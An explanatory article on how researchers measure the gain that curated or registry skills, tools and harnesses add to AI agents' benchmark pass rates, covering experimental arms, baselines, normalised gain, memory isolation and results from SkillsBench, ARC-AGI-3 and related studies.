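# Measuring how much skills and tools add to an AI agent

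## What does the experiment compare?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, reading files, running commands and using the results to decide what to do next. Since late 2025, many agents have also had access to *skills*, which are folders of written instructions for one kind of work, such as filling in PDF forms or analysing an X-ray measurement. Skills are easy to write and share, and people have published a huge number of them. Most of the experiments that try to measure how much they help date from 2026. Researchers run the same model on the same tasks with and without skills, then subtract the number of tasks it passes without them from the number it passes with them.

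The difference is easy to calculate but harder to interpret, because an agent has several parts and any of them can be the reason it succeeds.

### The parts of an agent

Suppose someone gives an agent a PDF application form and a page of notes, and asks it to fill in the form.

The *model* is the trained network that reads the request and produces text in reply; Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are models. On its own, it can write out what belongs in each box, but it cannot open or change the file. The *harness* is the program around the model, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. It manages the files, controls what enters the model's *context* (the text the model can take into account at any one moment), and runs the loop in which the model issues a command and gets a result back. A *configuration* is one model running in one harness. A *tool* is something the agent can execute.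 The important one here is a shell, which lets the agent run commands and small programs on the computer that holds the form.

With that much, an agent may already manage the form. A *skill* adds know-how. It is a folder containing a text file named SKILL.md and sometimes scripts and reference files. Anthropic introduced the format, and its *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) compares writing a skill to writing an onboarding guide for a new hire. Its example is a PDF skill, written because Claude understood PDFs well but had little ability to change them. The folder holds general instructions, a separate guide to forms, and a Python script that lists every field in a document. Anthropic has since released the format as an open standard, so agents from different companies can use the same folder. If nobody in the office has written such a folder, the person can look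 in a *registry*, a large public collection of skills by third parties.

*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats a tool as a single operation with a fixed interface, and a skill as a procedure of several steps together with the conditions for starting and stopping it. In *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a web-search function is a tool, but a package that wraps it in a routine for failed requests, such as falling back to an archived copy when a page times out, is a skill. Both surveys use "skill" broadly, for code and even for trained controllers. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 87 tasks with matching skills, uses it more narrowly, for folders with a SKILL.md, and notes that such a folder does nothing until a harness makes it available to a model. The narrower sense matters for the experiments.

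### How an agent loads a skill

When a session begins, the harness puts only the header of each SKILL.md into the context, not the rest of the folder. The header contains the skill's name and a description, and takes up about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Agent Skills*, Anthropic's documentation page for the format. The model has no other information about the skill at this point, so the description must cover both what the skill does and when to use it. The PDF skill's description lists extracting text, filling forms and merging documents, and instructs the model to use the skill whenever the user mentions PDFs or forms.

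When the request about the application form arrives, the model compares it with the headers. If the PDF skill looks relevant, the model runs a shell command that prints SKILL.md into the context, normally fewer than 5,000 tokens. SKILL.md refers to the separate guide on forms, which the model also opens because this request concerns a form. If the person had only wanted a summary of the document, the model could have left the guide closed, and it would have taken up no context. The model may then run the bundled script. Only the script's output enters the context, in this case a list of the form's fields. Anthropic calls this progressive disclosure.

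An agent can have a skill installed without using it. It may overlook the right folder because the description is vague, or open the folder but not follow the instructions, and in both cases the form comes back wrong. In *SkillBuffBench*, a testing protocol whose runs are still in progress, Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) plan to record which skills were available to the agent, which it loaded and which it invoked, separately from the score. They want this record because a skill the agent never selects needs a different fix from one it selects that doesn't help.

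### Why one pass rate is not enough

Most tests of agents report a *pass rate*, the share of tasks on which an automatic checker accepts the result. Li and colleagues object that this combines the effects of the model, the harness and any added know-how in a single number. If the application form comes back correct, the checker records a pass whether that was because the model could already fill in a PDF, because the harness came with a good PDF reader, or mostly because of the script in the skill folder.

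In the paper's data, the pass rate depends on the harness and the skills as well as the model. With the same skills available, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 61.2% of the tasks in Claude Code and 53.1% in OpenHands, an open-source harness. Without skills, it passed 43.0% and 42.1%, respectively. None of these four figures measures the model alone. The pass rate also isn't a simple sum of contributions from the model, the harness and the skills, because the choice of harness made little difference without skills.

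Researchers usually measure a part's contribution with an *ablation*, in which they remove the part, keep everything else the same, rerun the tasks, and attribute the change in score to that part. Each version of the experiment is called an *arm*, as in a clinical trial. For skills, four arms are worth distinguishing.

| Arm | What the agent has | What that means for the PDF form |
|---|---|---|
| Bare-model | No tools, no skills | It can only write out what belongs in each box |
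| No-skill | Its ordinary tools | It can write and run its own program to fill in the form |
| Curated | Its ordinary tools, plus skills that a person chose for the task | The PDF folder is already installed |
| Registry | Its ordinary tools, plus a large collection to search | A suitable folder may be somewhere among thousands |

Most published studies use the second row, the agent with its ordinary tools and no skills, as their baseline. Li and colleagues and Dong and colleagues do this, as do Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*. The survey *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026) also lists a benchmark of about 565 software-engineering tasks that pairs runs with and without skills. A likely reason for the choice is that the checkers inspect files the agent leaves behind, and a bare model cannot leave any. Without a bare-model arm, these studies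 cannot measure what the tools add, which is the no-skill pass rate minus the bare-model pass rate. The gains they report are what skills add to an agent that already has tools.

The curated arm favors the agent by installing the right skills, but the agent still has to notice that they apply. Dong and colleagues use the same task prompt in every arm and never name a skill in it. Liu and colleagues ran that version and another in which they told the agent to load every curated skill. The second version comes closer to measuring the most that the skills' content can do.

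Registry arms vary more between studies. Dong and colleagues install a library and let the harness choose skills in its normal way, with all the headers sharing the context. This stops working for large collections. At 100 tokens a header, the 34,198 public skills that Liu and colleagues collected would take up about 3.4 million tokens before the agent read its task. They instead built a search engine over the collection and had the agent query it and choose five candidates. They did this once with the curated skills in the collection and once without them, and the two versions measure different things, as the arithmetic below shows.

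### The gains, and an invented example

Four quantities come out of these arms, all of them built from pass rates on the same tasks:

- curated gain = pass rate in the curated arm − pass rate in the no-skill arm
- registry gain = pass rate in the registry arm − pass rate in the no-skill arm
- normalised gain = either gain ÷ (1 − pass rate in the no-skill arm)
- discovery loss = curated gain − registry gain

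Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It passes 30 without skills, 50 with curated skills chosen by a person, and 36 when it has to search a registry for skills. The curated gain is 20 percentage points and the registry gain is 6. The discovery loss is the 14-point difference, which means the agent keeps less than a third of the curated gain when it has to find its own skills. It failed 70 tasks without skills, so the normalised curated gain is 20/70, about 29%, and the normalised registry gain is 6/70, about 9%.

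Percentage points are easy to misread. Going from 30 passes to 50 out of 100 tasks is a gain of 20 points, but it is also two-thirds more passes than before, and a headline could accurately use either figure. The 20 points are also a net gain. With the skills, the agent may have passed 20 tasks it used to fail and still passed all the others it used to pass, or it may have passed 26 it used to fail and failed 6 it used to pass. Only the task-by-task results can distinguish the two cases.

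The normalised gain accounts for differences in baselines. A second invented model that goes from 80 passes to 90 gains only 10 points, half as many as the first, but its normalised gain is 50% because it has eliminated half of its remaining failures. Li and colleagues take the measure from Richard Hake, who used it in a 1998 survey of about six thousand physics students. In Li and colleagues' results, it can reverse a ranking based on points. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained more points from curated skills than GPT-5.5 in Codex did (23.2 against 19.7) but had the smaller normalised gain (31.8% against 37.0%), because it started from a much lower baseline. The gain in points is more useful for estimating how many more jobs will get done, and the normalised gain for comparing how far skills close the gap to a perfect score.

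The normalised gain counts every failed task as one the agent could have passed. If 10 of the 70 failures come from faulty checkers, no skill can turn them into passes, and the true headroom is 60. The measure is also sensitive to small changes when the pass rate is already high, so an agent that moves from 96 passes to 98 has a normalised gain of 50%.

The name "discovery loss" fits when the collection contains the curated skills, because a perfect searcher could then find them and lose nothing. Liu and colleagues removed those skills in their second version, so the 14 points would reflect both poor searching and a lack of suitable skills. The second version is more realistic for somebody whose task has no purpose-built skill anywhere.

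### How many skills are there?

Li and colleagues' 2026 snapshot contains 2,014,000 skills, of which 234,896 came directly from GitHub and similar sources, 1,773,213 from marketplaces and 5,891 from partners. They removed duplicates within each group but not between groups, so a skill that is both on GitHub and in a marketplace counts twice, and the number of different skills is lower by an unknown amount. The order of magnitude still seems right. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026), a study of how skills depend on one another, reports 1,640,440 listings in a single registry, SkillsMP, on 6 June 2026, about 87% of which were successfully downloaded. Li and colleagues' previous snapshot, from January 2026, held about 37,000 skills.

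This supply makes an agent's toolset open-ended, even though a skill is not itself a tool. A skill can bring scripts that the agent runs through its shell, and it can teach the agent to combine tools it already has in ways it would not have tried. Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory*, another public registry, offers installation with a single command for many agents. SkillsMP regularly copies new and changed skills from GitHub, so the same registry arm would search a different collection in June than in April. Even the large experiments use only a small fraction of the available skills. The 34,198 that Liu and colleagues used, after filtering for licence, format and duplicates, are under 2% of the two million.

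Skills vary in quality, and some are malicious. Jiang and colleagues describe a campaign that got nearly 1,200 malicious skills into a major marketplace. A developer who tests a model with its ordinary tools, or with a few dozen well-chosen skills, has therefore tested only one combination of tools and skills. Users will run the model with other combinations, including skills written after the test.

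That leaves two questions for any experiment of this kind. The first is how large the gain is, and whether it survives when no one picks the skills for the agent. The second is who or what produced the gain. In the invented example, the skill's author knew a procedure, the harness showed the model the skill's description, and the model recognised the description, read the file and carried out the steps. Another model given the same folder might have gained 5 points, or none. A developer describing the first model before its release could quote 30%, 36% or 50%, and each would be a correct pass rate for the same model on the same 100 tasks.

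## What has to stay the same between the runs?

Researchers can attribute a difference in pass rates to the skills only if nothing else changed between the two sets of runs. They can break this condition without noticing, and some of the resulting errors are larger than the gains they are trying to measure. The choice of baseline determines which parts of the agent the comparison holds constant.

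### Choosing the baseline

Suppose a researcher compares a bare model, which can't fill in the PDF form at all, with an agent that has a shell and a PDF skill. The agent often succeeds, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the shell. In the invented example from the previous section, the agent passed 30 of 100 tasks with its ordinary tools and 50 with curated skills added. If the bare model passes 2 of those tasks, the agent's gain over the bare model is 48 points, but 28 of them come from the ordinary tools.

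Tools can account for a very large share of an agent's score. In *SimuVerity*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents build working models in Simulink, a program that engineers use to simulate systems such as motors and batteries. On ten tasks picked for its high scores, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code scored 78.46 out of 100. It scored 18.23 without the tool server that connects it to Simulink, and 7.88 without simulation. These drops are probably a little exaggerated, because scores on tasks picked this way would tend to fall on a rerun anyway. Still, if a researcher gave the agent a simulator and a Simulink skill together and compared the result with the 7.88, the skill would seem to help a lot even if its folder were empty.

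Using the no-skill arm as the baseline avoids this, because both arms then have the ordinary tools. The gain still depends on which tools count as ordinary. An agent whose computer already has a good PDF library needs the skill's script less than one that has to write its own PDF code, so two careful studies can report different gains for the same model and skill.

### What happens when researchers take tools away

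In *AgentVista* (2026), the same search tool added about 8 percentage points to one model's score and nothing to another's. The benchmark consists of difficult questions about images, which a model can attempt without tools. Gemini 3 Pro answered 18.18% correctly without tools, 26.32% with web search alone, and 27.27% with the full set, which combined search with tools for manipulating images. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 13.40% both without tools and with search alone, and 17.70% with the full set. Nearly all of its gain came from the image tools.

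Other studies gave agents extra tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets programs called tool servers offer tools to any compatible agent. In *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), most models became more accurate when they could call such tools as well as operate a computer through its screen. By contrast, Song, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Help or Hurdle?*, tested six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 4, on 25 sets of questions and programming exercises. With the tools, accuracy was on average 9.5% lower in relative terms, and 17.0% lower on code. Qwen-2.5's score fell from 0.79 to 0.38 on one set of Python exercises, although GPT-4's rose from 0.39 to 0.65 on a set of maths problems.

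The two arms in that study differed in more than the tools. The prompts in the tool arm told the model to use the tools, and Song and colleagues analysed only the runs in which it did. If models search mostly when a question is hard for them, those runs contain harder questions than the full set. The tool arm would then score lower even if searching did no harm, unless the comparison arm covered the same questions.

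In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 questions that need no tool, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. They asked each question with and without a related tool available, such as a lookup for astronomical data, and did not tell the models whether to use it. Across six models, making the tool available lowered the share of correct answers from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, even though it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. It could identify an anemometer without a tool, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast hardly changed. These are small or fairly old models, and newer ones may not behave this way. Still, the result shows that a tool can lower a score just by being listed in the context, where the headers of installed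 skills are listed too.

*How Should Agents See Code?* (Sepidband, Shin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these studies to a skill experiment, because its baseline agent kept its ordinary tools. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, run with and without tool servers that supply a map of a code repository, such as which functions call which. On SWE-bench Pro, where the agent repairs real software, it resolved 49.0% of tasks without a map and 44.3% to 50.6% with one, depending on the kind of map. The maps helped more when the agent only had to find the file behind a Linux kernel bug. Its ten guesses included the right file 71.7% of the time without a map and 75.7% to 82.9% of the time with one. The agent could already search the code as text, so on repairs the maps mostly reduced how much it read (17% to 26% fewer tokens). The runs with maps also had extra lines in the prompt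 steering the agent towards the maps, and the experiment can't separate the effect of those lines from the effect of the maps.

Logs can show that an agent used a tool, but not whether the tool helped, so a second run without the tool is still needed. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent has to say what a glove in a photograph is made of. The agent writes and runs code that only displays the same photograph again, then answers correctly, but a model with no tools also answers correctly. The paper covers two agents trained to run code on images, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme. Of the problems DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solvable without them, and for Thyme the figure was 96.0%. These figures are generous because they count a problem if either the same agent without tools or a separately trained text-only model solved it.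 A stricter comparison uses only the same agent with tools forbidden. On the problems where DeepEyesV2 called a tool, only the version with tools was right 9.3% of the time, and only the version without them was right 9.4% of the time.

If an agent opened a skill and then passed a task, we can't tell from that log alone whether the skill made the difference. We also need a run on the same task without the skill.

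### SkillBuffBench's rules

Dong and colleagues wrote SkillBuffBench's protocol in November 2026 to rule out errors of this kind. The first version has four tasks, two from materials science and two from biology. It contains no results, and no later version seems to have appeared. The plan is to run each task three times in every combination of three skill arms, two memory settings (off and on) and four harnesses. That makes 288 runs per model, or 3,168 for the current pool of eleven models. Within a configuration, only the skill arm and the memory setting change.

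Dong and colleagues compare no-skill, curated and registry arms. Without the registry arm, readers would credit the skills for the work of the person who selected them, and might expect the curated gain from an ordinary installation. Without the curated arm, a small gain would look like evidence that the skills are poor, even though the agent may have picked the wrong one.

The agent's memory also has to stay the same, which is easier to overlook. Harnesses read standing instruction files at the start of every session, and Claude Code also reloads notes that the agent wrote for itself. Suppose the agent fills in the PDF form without a skill, discovers that the form's checkboxes need an unusual value, and saves a note about it. If the next run is in the curated arm, the agent reads the note and the skill gets credit for the note's help. If the curated run comes first, the note helps the no-skill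 arm and makes the skill look useless. Repeated runs also stop being independent, because later runs can benefit from earlier ones. Dong and colleagues therefore take their main results from runs with memory off. They separately compare runs with memory on, in which the agent may draw on earlier successful runs, to see whether a skill still helps an agent that remembers doing the task before.

Paturi and colleagues have some evidence that history matters, although it comes from within a single conversation. After the models had used the tool once on a suitable question, they recovered 410 of the 1,056 answers they had lost when the tool appeared, but lost 232 others they had kept. A small change in the average can hide many changes in individual answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash moved only from 59.4% to 56.0%, but it gained 64 answers and lost 81.

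Switching off an agent's memory setting isn't enough to keep runs separate. Each run gets a new workspace and session, and shares no history, cache or memory store with any other run. If a harness can't disable its memory, the run gets an empty one. Nothing a run produces goes into a later run's context. Otherwise, an agent could find a script left over from an earlier attempt, and the script would be wrongly credited to the skill or the model. In SkillsBench, Li and colleagues similarly build a new container with fixed software versions for every run.

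Every harness should also run every model. Claude models usually appear in Claude Code and GPT models in Codex, so a difference between two rows of a results table may come from the model, the harness or how well the two work together. Dong and colleagues compare models only in the same harness, and harnesses only with the same model.

Each task lists the tools it allows and their versions. Dong and colleagues match each harness's tools to equivalents on that list and switch off any tool that only one harness has. Otherwise, a harness with a good built-in PDF reader would show a smaller gain from the PDF skill, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the harness uses skills poorly, when the skill only had less to add. Dong and colleagues say they evaluate agents as people use them, but people don't normally use a harness with its distinctive tools removed. The results will therefore be better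 for explaining a gain than for predicting what a customer of one of these products would get.

By default, an agent can reach only the model it runs on and any service that the task declares, such as a database of crystal structures. This is mainly to stop the agent from looking up a published answer, which the experiment would count as ability. It also keeps skills out of the no-skill arm, where an agent with open internet access could download a public one. Dong and colleagues go further and discard any run that tries to reach a blocked source. That could bring back the problem in Song and colleagues' study. If a skill's instructions point to a website, more curated runs than no-skill runs will try to open it and be discarded, and the remaining runs in the two arms will no longer be comparable. Reporting the number of discarded runs in each arm would show whether this had happened.

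The last rule is that every arm gets the same prompt, and not every study follows it. According to *MedSkill-E²* (2026), SWE-Skills-Bench loads the full skill with a command and OpenSkillEval tells the agent to use the skill, and both compare the result with a no-skill arm. Those designs mix the effect of the skill with the effect of the instruction, which can be large. Paturi and colleagues raised one model's share of correct answers by 45.6 percentage points by adding one sentence about the tool's scope to the system instructions. For comparison, the average gain from curated skills in SkillsBench is 16.6 percentage points.

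Dong and colleagues set the same limits on steps, time and tokens in every arm, and rerun or flag any run that fails because of a network fault or a refused software licence. Otherwise, a temporary problem at a model provider could be mistaken for an effect of the skill.

### How much the harness changes a skill's gain

In SkillsBench, Li and colleagues ran three models on the same 87 tasks in two harnesses each, the model developer's own and OpenHands. The experiment as a whole was not fully crossed.

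| Model | Harness | No skills | Curated skills | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenHands | 33.8% | 52.8% | 19.0 |

(Li and colleagues calculated the gains before rounding, so one of them is a tenth of a point off.)

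In all three pairs, the gain is 4 to 7 points larger in the developer's own harness. The developers may have trained their models to use skills the way their own harness presents them, but three pairs are too few to establish that, and the differences are small enough that they could be partly due to chance. A larger gain also doesn't have to mean a better agent. GPT-5.5 gained less in OpenHands but passed slightly more tasks there with skills, because its baseline there was higher.

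The other twelve models ran only in OpenHands, which makes the full results easy to misread. In OpenHands, Opus 4.8 did better than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, by 45.7% to 42.1% without skills and by 54.1% to 53.1% with them. But Opus 4.7 also ran in Claude Code, where it passed 61.2% with skills, and comparing that figure with Opus 4.8's 54.1% in OpenHands would make the newer model look worse.

### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

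The largest published harness effect of the year did not involve skills. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in another, the Provider Adapter. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize runs, is a set of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The score measures how few actions the model needs compared with human players, so it is not a pass rate.

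Those two figures also come from different reasoning settings, which control how much the model thinks before it acts. The 62.7% is at the maximum setting and the 99.9% is at "high", a lower setting. With both at maximum, the comparison is 62.7% against 98.6%, and with both at "high", it is 54.8% against 99.9%.

The harnesses differ in what the model can remember during a game. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses the earlier part of a long conversation, which OpenAI calls compaction.

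Two months earlier, OpenAI had complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game from scratch each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI didn't publish a separate score for each setting. It also has an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize has since run Astra both ways itself and found a bigger gap.

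ARC Prize now reports both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under identical conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows how a model does with the features its developer built for it. Some press coverage mixed the two. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which TNW itself had printed. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Astra still leads by about 55 points, but the other 37 points or so of the reported gap came from the change of harness and a small change of reasoning setting.

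SkillBuffBench's memory rules wouldn't control for this difference, because they govern what passes from one run to the next and the difference arises within a single run. The only way to control for it is to compare arms within the same harness. The choice of harness also affects an experiment's other apparent findings. In the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning setting, while in the Provider Adapter every setting scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. A researcher studying reasoning effort would conclude that it matters a great deal in the first and hardly at all in the second, partly because scores near 100% have little room to rise. Similarly, a skill that taught the model to take good notes would probably raise scores a lot in the Standard harness and hardly at all in the Provider Adapter.

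### Is the harness as important as the model?

The choice of model usually affects an agent's score more than the choice of harness, at least on average. In Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark cited in *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses running the same model and 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimates separate effects for eight models and four harnesses across many benchmarks, and finds that the effects of models span a range 5.2 times as wide as those of harnesses. For a developer choosing between a strong model and a strong harness, the model is generally the better choice.

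These averages can hide large differences, though, because a harness may help one model and hurt another. Suppose model A scores 60 in the first harness and 50 in the second, and model B scores 50 and 60. Both harnesses average 55 and so do both models. A calculation like Harbor-Index's, which has one term for each model and one for each harness but none for the combination, would find that neither matters. Yet changing the harness moves each model's score by 10 points. *MedicalHarness* (2026) handles this by dividing the variation in scores into four parts, which are due to the model, the harness, their interaction and the differences between repeated runs. It then defines the harness share as

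(harness variation + interaction variation) ÷ total variation,

where each variation is a sum of squared differences from the mean. In the invented case the harness share is 100%, all of it interaction.

Experiments have found such interactions. In *SciWorkBench* (2026), GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi K3 consistently did better on scientific work in Claude Code than in Codex, while Gemini 3.5 Flash consistently did better in Codex. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models within a benchmark. The best harness for a model can also depend on the work. The same study found that Kimi in Codex scored below its baseline on one benchmark and above it on another. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which covers 66 configurations, found that the same model can also cost several times more in one harness than in another.

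Some of these reversals could be chance, since comparing enough combinations will turn up a few that stand out. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested for this with ten models, seven harnesses and 274 tasks. It chose the best harness for each model on some of the tasks and checked the choice on held-out tasks. In each of 20 repetitions, choosing a harness per model gave more full marks than using one harness for all models, so at least part of the fit between a model and a harness carries over to new tasks.

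## How much do curated skills add?

In the later 2026 edition of SkillsBench, curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 percentage points. Two other studies that ran the same agents with and without skills found gains of 11.9 points and 0.3 points. Much of the difference comes from which tasks each team chose, how the skills were matched to those tasks, and what counted as success.

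### How SkillsBench works

Li and colleagues collected 400 candidate tasks from 142 contributors and accepted 87, in eight domains that include software engineering, natural science, office work and finance. Each contributor supplied an instruction, a container with the data, a reference solution, an automatic checker and one or more skills. In one office task, the agent has to build Excel pivot tables from population and income data. Contributors estimated how long each task would take a specialist without AI, and reviewers who knew the field checked the estimates. Six tasks had estimates under an hour, and 28 had estimates over four hours.

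The instructions never mention the skills, so the agent has to notice them. A run normally passes only if all of the checker's tests succeed, and no AI judge is involved. A few checkers give partial credit, but this hardly affects the result. Counting only full passes, the pass rate is 31.3% without skills and 47.7% with them, a gain of 16.4 points.

The experiment covers 15 models in OpenHands plus the three repeats in developers' own harnesses, or 18 configurations. Each configuration attempted every task three times in each arm, for a total of 9,396 runs. A task's score is the average of its three runs, and the pass rate is the average of these scores over the 87 tasks.

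Every configuration scored higher with the skills. The smallest gain was 4.1 points, for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (16.0% to 20.1%), and the largest was 25.7 points, for GLM 5.1 (32.7% to 58.4%). The average normalised gain was 25.5%, meaning the skills closed about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. These figures include runs in which the agent never opened a skill. Depending on the configuration, agents opened at least one in 46% to 99% of runs.

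The skills didn't make agents slower on average. Claude Opus 4.7 in OpenHands went from 10.0 minutes per task to 6.5. The effect on cost was mixed. In the same harness, a run with Claude Opus 4.8 cost $22.70 without skills and $14.02 with them, but Gemini 3.1 Pro used more than twice as many tokens with skills.

### Where the gain comes from

The ten tasks that improved most account for 7.7 points of the 16.6-point average gain. Their pass rates rose by 67 points on average, while the other 77 tasks gained about 10 points on average.

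One of the ten asks the agent to find river stations at risk of flooding from streamflow records. Without skills, agents set simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and they passed 1.9% of the time. The pass rate rose to 68.5% with a skill that specified the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, the standard method of the US Geological Survey, and gave the function calls for it. That distribution probably appears in the training data of many of these models, but without the skill they didn't identify it as the one a hydrologist would use here. In another of the ten, agents had to schedule jobs on factory machines around maintenance periods. They never passed without skills because their schedules ignored the maintenance, and they passed 55.6% of the time with a skill that explained how to formulate the problem for a solver.

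The gain also varies by domain, from 28.8 points in Natural Science to 9.7 in Mathematics. Natural Science has 14 tasks, including four of the ten most improved in the benchmark. Those four account for about 18 of its 28.8 points. The other ten gained about 15 points on average, close to the average for the whole benchmark. Mathematics has only eight tasks, which range from formal proofs to planning bus routes. Li and colleagues say that results for domains with fewer than eight tasks, which are Cybersecurity and Media, should be treated as descriptive. It seems reasonable to treat all the domain figures that way, because any of them could have changed a lot if four or five of the submitted tasks had been different.

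### The tasks that got worse

Agents did worse with skills than without them on 13 of the 87 tasks. Li and colleagues compared transcripts from both conditions and found three recurring reasons.

- The skill led the agent to a heavier method than the task needed. On a task about adaptive cruise control, an elaborate optimisation procedure crowded out a simpler way to get a valid answer.
- A general recipe displaced a better approach that the agent would have taken by itself, for instance when it had to translate a program from Python to Scala.
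- The skill required a framework or format that the agent couldn't debug when something went wrong. This happened on a task involving Suricata, a program that detects network intrusions.

They advise skill authors to mark which steps are optional, say when the skill doesn't apply, and include a fallback for when the recommended tool fails.

The advice is sensible, but it rests on small losses. With 18 configurations and three runs each, every task has 54 runs per arm. Li and colleagues name nine of the tasks that got worse, and the largest loss among them is 7.4 points, or four runs out of 54. The Python-to-Scala task lost 1.9 points, or one run. Some of the 13 tasks would probably show gains if somebody repeated the experiment. The transcripts are therefore better evidence for the three explanations than the scores are, and none of the nine is a clear case of a skill doing serious damage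 across many models. An average over 18 configurations could still hide real harm to one or two of them. In the first edition, from February 2026, skills lowered the pass rate on one task, taxonomy-tree-merge, by 39.3 points, but the later edition doesn't include that task.

### The February edition and its reviewers

The first edition of SkillsBench, from February 2026, reported that curated skills raised the pass rate by 16.2 points, from 24.3% to 40.6%. It had 84 tasks in 11 domains, with seven configurations and five runs per cell. The later edition includes none of those seven models and has an average baseline almost ten points higher, but the gain is nearly the same. This is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on one generation of models. It isn't an independent replication, though, because the same team ran both editions and many of the tasks carried over.

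*SkillsBench Review*, published by Evaluating Evals, critiques the February edition in detail. It praises the paired design and the vetting of tasks but argues that the tasks are a poor sample of professional work. The most striking gains in the February paper were in Healthcare (51.9 points) and Manufacturing (41.9 points), which had two and three tasks respectively, and there were no legal tasks. The review attributes the poor sample to two decisions. Contributors were rewarded with co-authorship, which matters more to a graduate student than to a doctor or a lawyer. Every task also needed a checker that could return pass or fail automatically, which rules out work such as judging whether a non-compete clause is enforceable.

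Its other criticism is that contributors wrote the skills along with the tasks. For every skill file the review examined, the task's author had also committed the skill. One task asks the agent to analyse changes in hedge funds' holdings between the second and third quarters of 2025, and the script in the matching skill compares holdings from those same two quarters. The skill doesn't contain the answer, but its author clearly had this task in mind. Outside the benchmark, an agent usually has to rely on something a stranger wrote for a related problem, so the review concludes that the 16.2-point gain may be an upper bound.

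That fairly describes what to expect from public skills. It applies less well when a company writes a skill for its own monthly report, because the author knows the task and the skill normally matches it closely. The review notes that people mostly write skills for work they do often. Even on the benchmark's own tasks, skills could add more than 16.2, because agents didn't open them in many runs.

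The way tasks were selected is another reason to expect a large gain. Contributors had to confirm that their task was significantly easier with skills, and reviewers ran candidate tasks with and without skills before accepting them. The later edition's criteria exclude tasks that can be solved without procedural guidance. Reviewers can't have required a gain very strictly, since agents did worse on 13 tasks with skills, but the average still describes tasks that people picked partly because skills help with them.

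Li and colleagues don't reply to the review directly in the later edition, but they partly fix the problem with small domains. They merged the 11 domains into eight and moved both Healthcare tasks into Natural Science, which removed the 51.9-point figure. They also more than doubled the number of configurations. In an appendix, they concede that the benchmark represents "an optimistic scenario", since its skills average 10.1 out of 12 on their own quality scale and public skills average 6.2. The main criticisms still stand. The checkers are still automatic, and no task uses the AI judges that the new task format allows. Contributors still package skills with their tasks. The hedge-fund task also remains, and its pass rate rises from 0% to 68.5% with skills.

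### Resource2Skill: 11.9 points

The review suggested having one person write the task and another write the skill without seeing the task. Fan, Di and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Resource2Skill*. Their system automatically turns tutorial videos, code repositories and articles into a library of skills for seven kinds of authoring work, including slides, spreadsheets, web pages, 3D scenes and music. The person who wrote the test tasks, 80 for each kind of work, saw neither the library nor the agent. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano.

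The agents scored 56.8% on average with the library and 45.0% without it, a gain of 11.9 points when calculated from unrounded scores. Every model improved in every kind of work. The setup differs slightly from the curated arm defined earlier, because the agents searched the library themselves instead of being given skills chosen for each task. The library was built for the right kind of software, so it is much easier to search than a general registry.

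The scores are an AI judge's ratings of each finished product on five criteria, not pass rates. The judge didn't know which system had made each product. For everything except music, the judge was GPT-5.4, one of the models being tested, so its preferences might resemble the agents'. Like the judge, human raters in a small check of 40 product pairs preferred the versions made with skills, choosing them in 85.5% of the ratings that weren't ties.

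Much of the average gain comes from Unreal Engine, a program for building 3D games. Agents gained 32 to 39 points there, compared with an average of 8 points in the other six kinds of work. Without skills, the agents often failed to build even a minimal scene, and any product below a minimum quality scored zero. A skill that gets the agent just past that threshold therefore raises its score a lot.

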